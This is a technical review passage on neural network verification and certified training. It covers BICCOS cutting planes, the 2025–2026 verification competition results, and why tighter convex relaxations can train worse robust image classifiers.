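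Cuts help most on problems like these. Zhang and colleagues considered only these two of the eight scored benchmarks in 2021 suitable for testing their method. Two of the others had so few inputs that splitting the input region worked better, and three used networks small enough for a MILP solver to handle directly. Most of the properties in the last benchmark had counterexamples.

### Cuts from solved subproblems

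CPLEX is too slow to provide cuts for larger networks. On image classifiers for 100 or 200 classes, it could not solve even the first LP within 200 seconds. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, by Zhou, Brix and colleagues, introduces BICCOS to find cuts without a MILP solver.

Suppose the verifier proves the property for the case where neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active, so a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1. In general, a solved subproblem gives the cut

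(sum of a over neurons fixed active) − (sum of a over neurons fixed inactive) ≤ k − 1,

where k is the number of neurons fixed active.

These inequalities remove true network states, so they are not cuts in the strict sense. But the verifier has already proved that the removed states satisfy the property, so every possible counterexample remains. With inferred cuts, the computed bound can be higher than the network's true minimum, but a positive bound still proves the property.

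An inferred cut doesn't help elsewhere in the same search tree, because any other subproblem differs from the solved one in the state of at least one split neuron and so already satisfies the cut. To strengthen the cut, BICCOS tries to prove the solved subproblem again with fewer neurons fixed.

In the toy network without the shift, for example, the property is again that the output stays above −5. With neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive, the lower bound is −4, which proves this case and gives the cut a₁ − a₂ ≤ 0. If we no longer fix neuron 1, the triangle relaxation still gives −4. The proof therefore needs only neuron 2 to be inactive, so the stronger cut a₂ ≥ 1 holds for every possible counterexample. The toy network's tree is too small for this to save any work, but in a larger tree the cut could tighten every subproblem that had not yet split neuron 2.

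To decide which neurons to release, BICCOS scores each one by how much the bound improved when the search split it. It keeps every neuron whose split condition has a positive multiplier. Of the rest, it releases the half with the lowest scores, then recomputes the bound. If the proof still holds, the shorter cut applies to all remaining subproblems. BICCOS can also merge cuts. For example, a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 and a₁ − a₂ ≤ 0 together give a₁ ≤ 1/2, which forces a₁ to be 0.

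BICCOS explores the tree level by level because subproblems near the top have fewer fixed neurons and so give stronger cuts. It can begin with a multi-tree search, which grows several shallow trees with different first splits. A cut from one tree is valid in all the others, where it may be useful even without strengthening. After this search, BICCOS keeps only the tree it expanded most often.

### Which parts of BICCOS help

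The next table gives the percentage of properties verified. The first seven rows are networks from Dathathri and colleagues, most of them adversarially trained, and the last two are the larger image classifiers. "Basic" means inferred cuts with strengthening. "Automatic" adds multi-tree search, CPLEX cuts or both, depending on the size of the problem. The last column gives an upper limit on this percentage, obtained from attacks.

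| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS, basic | Basic with multi-tree search | BICCOS, automatic | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 45.5 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 42.5 | 47.5 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
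| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.0 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv-4 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 60.5 | 62.0 | 63.5 |
| oval (30 properties) | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

Basic BICCOS verified more properties than β-CROWN on every benchmark. On the oval networks, though, CPLEX's cuts were clearly better than the cuts BICCOS infers, and combining the two worked best. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, CPLEX produced no cuts, so GCP-CROWN did no better than β-CROWN. Inferred cuts raised the number of verified properties from 119 to 125 on CIFAR-100 and from 135 to 140 on TinyImageNet, out of 200 each.

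Adding multi-tree search to the basic version of BICCOS helps on two of the ten benchmarks, makes no difference on four and hurts on the other four. These results do not support the BICCOS paper's claim that multi-tree search "significantly boosts performance". On CNN-B-Adv, multi-tree search alone raises the basic version's result from 52.0% to 52.5%. The 54.5% that the paper cites as an example of the improvement comes from the automatic version.

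Cuts reduced the search much more on some benchmarks than on others. For CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, the mean number of subproblems fell from 63,810 with β-CROWN to 18,614 with basic BICCOS and 9,903 with the automatic version. On TinyImageNet it barely changed, from 907 to 903. These averages cover only the properties that each method solved by branching, so BICCOS's figures may include harder ones. It is still unclear how much of the small gain on TinyImageNet came from the cuts. Strengthening took 3 to 20 seconds in total on hard properties, so BICCOS is less useful with a very short time limit.

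### Cuts in the 2025 and 2026 competitions

The α,β-CROWN team won the annual verification competition for the fourth year in a row in 2024 (Wyllie, 2024, *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*). In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in 2025 and 2026 combined linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch-and-bound.

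The 2026 competition had 3,373 properties in its regular track. The table shows the four leading tools and the main techniques their developers describe.

| Tool | Score | Properties solved | Proofs among these | Main techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | Bound propagation, branch-and-bound, cuts from GCP-CROWN and BICCOS |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | Bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, MILP, branch-and-bound |
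| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | Zonotopes, branch-and-bound |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | Clause learning, bounds from abstraction, LPs |

Of the thirteen tools, only α,β-CROWN lists cutting planes in its description, and none lists joint hulls like those of k-ReLU or PRIMA. Some use cuts indirectly, through MILP solvers that generate their own. NeuralSAT's clause learning is related to BICCOS, since it records combinations of ReLU states that cannot lead to a counterexample. The BICCOS paper notes that such methods use these records to skip cases, but not to tighten the bounds of subproblems that have not yet split the neurons involved.

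As far as its description shows, Vibecheck uses no cuts in its bound propagation, yet it finished less than 3% behind α,β-CROWN. This suggests that a verifier can do very well on these benchmarks without cuts, but the competition scores whole tools, so the difference does not measure what cuts contribute. The clearest evidence for cuts still comes from the GCP-CROWN and BICCOS experiments on convolutional and residual image classifiers. Both methods were developed for ReLU networks, while several of the 2026 benchmarks also contain other nonlinear functions, such as sigmoid and softmax.

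The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. α,β-CROWN must have settled some of VGG16's 18 properties, because it scored 2,344 points across 24 regular benchmarks worth at most 100 each, which requires at least 44 points on every one. But some of those properties allow changes to only a single pixel, which makes them much easier to verify than properties that allow changes to the whole image.

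Cuts have brought a measured gain only on much smaller networks. The BICCOS paper reports 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters for its CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers, but Ladner and colleagues list only 2.5 to 3.8 million for the 2024 versions of these benchmarks, which were still in use in 2026. The BICCOS figures may include larger networks from the 2022 version.

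## Does the gap matter for networks trained to be verified?

Cutting planes and joint constraints give tighter bounds on an already trained network. Certified training instead shapes the network so that a verifier can bound it easily. Salman and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that their barrier need not hinder this approach. Their example was interval bound propagation (IBP), which trains a network using bounds from interval arithmetic. These bounds are very loose on ordinary networks, yet a carefully tuned version of IBP had reached the best certified accuracy at the time. Salman and colleagues still expected tighter bounds to give better results in every case, but in later training experiments they often gave worse ones.

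### A loss built from the verifier's bound

The usual training loss for a two-class classifier is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is the correct class's score minus the other class's score. Robust training would ideally minimise this loss at the allowed input with the smallest margin. Finding that input is the verification problem, so training has to use an approximation.

Suppose the smallest margin in the box is 1, PGD finds an input with a margin of 1.2, and a relaxation proves only that the margin is at least −1. Adversarial training uses PGD's input and gets a loss of 0.26, slightly below the true worst-case loss of 0.31. Certified training uses the proven bound and gets a loss of 1.31.

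Gradient descent can lower the certified loss by raising the true margin or by tightening the bound, for instance by making unstable neurons stable. The second effect helps explain why the triangle relaxation was so accurate on Salman and colleagues' networks trained for verification. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) also found that certified training leaves fewer neurons active. But these changes restrict what the network can learn, which usually lowers its natural accuracy, the share of unaltered images it classifies correctly.

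### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with each of five relaxations and verified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured each relaxation's tightness as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε on a separate, normally trained network. The last three columns give the percentage of images certified at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

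| Relaxation | Tightness | Loss has jumps | Highly sensitive | MNIST, convolutional | MNIST, fully connected | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | No | No | 86.8 | 74.0 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | Yes | No | 83.7 | 57.0 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | Yes | Yes | 75.4 | 70.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | No | Yes | 69.8 | 64.2 | 22.8 |
| CROWN (DeepPoly) | 3.36 | Yes | Yes | 70.2 | 57.3 | out of memory |

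hBox treats affine layers exactly and uses intervals only for unstable ReLUs. CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals for the hidden neurons and CROWN for the output. IBP gave the best result in five of the six tests, which also covered clothing images and house numbers. The exception was a fully connected network for clothing images, where CROWN-IBP (R) certified 41.1% and IBP 40.4%.

The cause must lie partly in the training process. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so it certifies at least as many images as IBP on the network that is best for IBP. With a perfect optimiser, training with hBox could therefore never certify fewer of the training images than training with IBP. Jovanović and colleagues attribute the failure of hBox and the other tight relaxations to two properties of the loss.

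One is discontinuity. Take a network with a single weight w that computes

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, for x between −1 and 1.

For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum of y is 1. DeepPoly chooses the lower line that gives the smaller area. When w ≤ 0, it uses slope 0 and returns the exact bound, 1, but when w is just above 0, it switches to slope 1 and returns w. Lowering w from 0.1 to −0.1 raises the bound from 0.1 to 1, although judging by the gradient at 0.1, the bound should fall. The switch between lines causes this jump, not tightness itself, since the full triangle gives the exact minimum throughout. hBox jumps where a neuron becomes stable, because it then replaces a wide interval with an exact equation. IBP and DeepZ have no jumps.

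The other property is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bounds become as functions of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ along the gradient and write each output bound as a ratio of two polynomials in δ. For IBP and hBox, the degree of these polynomials is 1. For DeepZ and CROWN, with H hidden layers of M neurons, it can reach

2 · 3ᴴ⁻¹ · Mᴴ,

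or 60,000 for two layers of 100 neurons. This is only an upper limit, but a loss of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

These two properties could explain IBP's lead, but they don't predict how the other relaxations rank. CROWN-IBP (R) has both flaws, yet it beat DeepZ, which has only one, in all six tests.

In a more controlled experiment, Jovanović and colleagues started from IBP and widened every neuron's interval. Widening it by 1 on each side reduced the share of certified MNIST images to 80.0%, so looseness does harm training. They then made the amount of widening jump as the weights changed, without ever exceeding 1. The certified share was 81.8% with few jumps but 57.0% with very many. They also tried to repair the tight relaxations. For example, fixing CROWN's lower slope at 1 removes the switch between lines but creates new jumps where neurons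 become inactive. None of the modified relaxations did better than IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

Smoothing the loss should help if its shape is the problem. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) replace the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over small, normally distributed random changes to those weights. They prove that the smoothed loss is always continuous and differentiable. In the example with one weight, the jump at w = 0 becomes a steep but continuous slope. Too little smoothing leaves bad local minima in place, while too much flattens the good ones as well.

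Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient in two ways:

- PGPE adds a random change to the weights, subtracts the same change, and compares the two losses. It repeats this for 128 random changes and moves the weights in the directions that lowered the loss. It never needs the gradient of the relaxation.
- RGS averages the ordinary gradients at two randomly changed settings of the weights. It is up to 40 times faster than PGPE, but it has no guarantee when the loss has jumps, because a gradient contains no information about a jump.

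The first test used tiny convolutional networks with 5,000 to 7,000 parameters. The table gives the percentage of images certified by MN-BaB, the branch-and-bound verifier with multi-neuron constraints.

| Dataset | ε | IBP, ordinary gradient | DeepPoly, ordinary gradient | IBP, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 87.02 | 91.53 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.00 | 74.28 |
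| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 34.09 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 21.75 | 22.19 |

With PGPE, DeepPoly beats IBP in every row, as its tightness would suggest. But part of the reversal comes from PGPE making IBP worse. DeepPoly with PGPE beats ordinarily trained IBP only at the two small radii. The PGPE runs also started from adversarially trained networks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing.

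RGS made larger networks possible. The next table is for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. MTL-IBP is a leading method that minimises a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss.

| Network | Parameters | Training | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5 | 281,000 | IBP | 54.92% | 45.36% |
| CNN5 | 281,000 | DeepPoly | 65.43% | 53.16% |
| CNN5 | 281,000 | MTL-IBP | 67.03% | 53.81% |
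| CNN5 | 281,000 | DeepPoly with RGS | 67.88% | 54.91% |
| CNN5-L | 1.25 million | MTL-IBP | 70.60% | 56.36% |
| CNN5-L | 1.25 million | DeepPoly with RGS | 72.64% | 59.34% |
| CNN7 | 17.2 million | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% |
| CNN7 | 17.2 million | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% |

(Balauca and colleagues print 63.24% as the last certified accuracy, but this is an older published result. The value from *CTBENCH* is 64.41%.)

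DeepPoly with RGS is the best method on both smaller networks. But on CNN5, DeepPoly beats IBP by almost 8 points even without smoothing, and RGS adds less than 2. So the paradox does not hold in this setting, and most of the gain over IBP comes from the tighter relaxation.

The advantage disappears at larger radii. For CNN5 at ε = 8/255, DeepPoly with RGS certifies 25.25% of the images and IBP certifies 29.12%. Starting from the IBP network and continuing training with DeepPoly and RGS gives 29.25%, still below MTL-IBP's 29.62%. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii produce many more unstable neurons, so a network needs IBP's strong restrictions to remain verifiable.

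Training also takes far longer. Training CNN5 on CIFAR-10 for 160 passes over the data takes about 350 GPU-hours, at the reported 2.2 GPU-hours per pass. IBP takes one hour on a single GPU, and MTL-IBP just over three. RGS only doubles the time of DeepPoly training, so most of the time goes into computing the bounds. Balauca and colleagues could not train CNN7 this way, and with that larger network, MTL-IBP beats their best result by 5 points.

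### How much accuracy certified training gives up

Comparisons between training methods often used different verifiers and poorly tuned baselines. *CTBENCH* retrained the main methods on CNN7 with careful tuning and verified all the certified networks with MN-BaB. Each cell below lists natural accuracy, certified accuracy and the percentage of images still classified correctly under attack.

| Dataset | ε | Adversarial training (PGD) | IBP | MTL-IBP |
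|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.47, about 0, 98.97 | 98.87, 98.26, 98.27 | 99.18, 98.37, 98.44 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.43, about 0, 93.83 | 98.54, 93.80, 94.30 | 98.74, 93.90, 94.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67, about 0, 72.41 | 67.49, 55.99, 56.10 | 78.82, 64.41, 67.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 78.71, about 0, 35.93 | 48.51, 35.28, 35.48 | 54.28, 35.41, 36.02 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78, about 0, 33.16 | 26.77, 19.82, 19.84 | 35.97, 27.73, 28.49 |

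The zeros for adversarial training rest on only ten images per setting, none of which MN-BaB could certify in 1,000 seconds.

A better verifier could gain almost nothing on the certified networks. The difference between the last two numbers in a cell is at most 0.5 points for IBP and 3.28 points for MTL-IBP, and no other certified method in the benchmark has a larger gap. This gap remains after branch-and-bound with joint constraints, so it does not measure how well the triangle relaxation alone would do. The verifier matters more for MTL-IBP than for IBP because MTL-IBP's loss is not a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss. The final certificates are still sound because they come from MN-BaB.

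The loss is in natural accuracy instead. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is within a point of the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack, but its natural accuracy is 24 points lower. At ε = 2/255, MTL-IBP is about 10 points below adversarial training in natural accuracy and 8 points below in robust accuracy. Loose training bounds probably account for part of this, given how much natural accuracy CNN5 gained from DeepPoly at the same radius.

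Better tuning also narrowed the differences between certified methods. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy was 0.47 points in earlier publications and is 0.13 in *CTBENCH*. CROWN-IBP, which adds linear bounds, has a higher certified accuracy than plain IBP in three of the benchmark's five settings, although *CTBENCH* calls interval bounds the most effective relaxation for training.

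Newer work has kept the interval bounds and changed other parts of the loss. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) first trains a teacher network adversarially. He then trains a second network on a mixture of adversarial outputs and interval bounds, and penalizes differences between the values in its last hidden layer and the teacher's. De Palma reports a significantly better balance between natural and certified accuracy, and the second network is far easier to certify than its teacher.

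### Would multi-neuron relaxations train better networks?

Mao and colleagues suggest that training with multi-neuron relaxations may work better than current methods. They base this on their theorem that every continuous piecewise linear function has an encoding that P1 can bound exactly. They leave practical algorithms to future work.

The theorem does not show that training would find such a network. Its proof requires the exact bounds, which are unknown during training, and applies to one fixed input region, while a classifier must be robust around every image. Interval arithmetic has a similar guarantee for approximate encodings, but Jovanović and colleagues note that the networks found by IBP training fall far short of that theoretical limit. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that training with P1 would find such a network.

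These papers also do not measure how smooth a multi-neuron loss would be. It could jump wherever the verifier changes how it groups neurons or which constraints it uses. PGPE could smooth these jumps, and Balauca and colleagues say it would work with multi-neuron constraints because it needs no gradients, but they did not try this. The closest method they tested was α-CROWN, a single-neuron method with optimised slopes, on a network with 1,100 parameters. It certified 85.15% of MNIST images, compared with 85.00% for DeepPoly, but the test allowed only one optimisation step for the slopes.

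Computing time is a more immediate obstacle. PRIMA's basic LP with joint constraints took 17 seconds per image on a small digit classifier. Bounding all 60,000 MNIST training images 70 times at that speed would take more than two years on one machine, and PGPE would need hundreds of bounds for each image. Bounding only a few neurons together, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* does for verification, would be faster but would lose some of the precision that motivates the idea. A limited search of papers from October 2025 onwards found no attempt to train a network with multi-neuron relaxations, so Mao and colleagues' suggestion appears to be untested.
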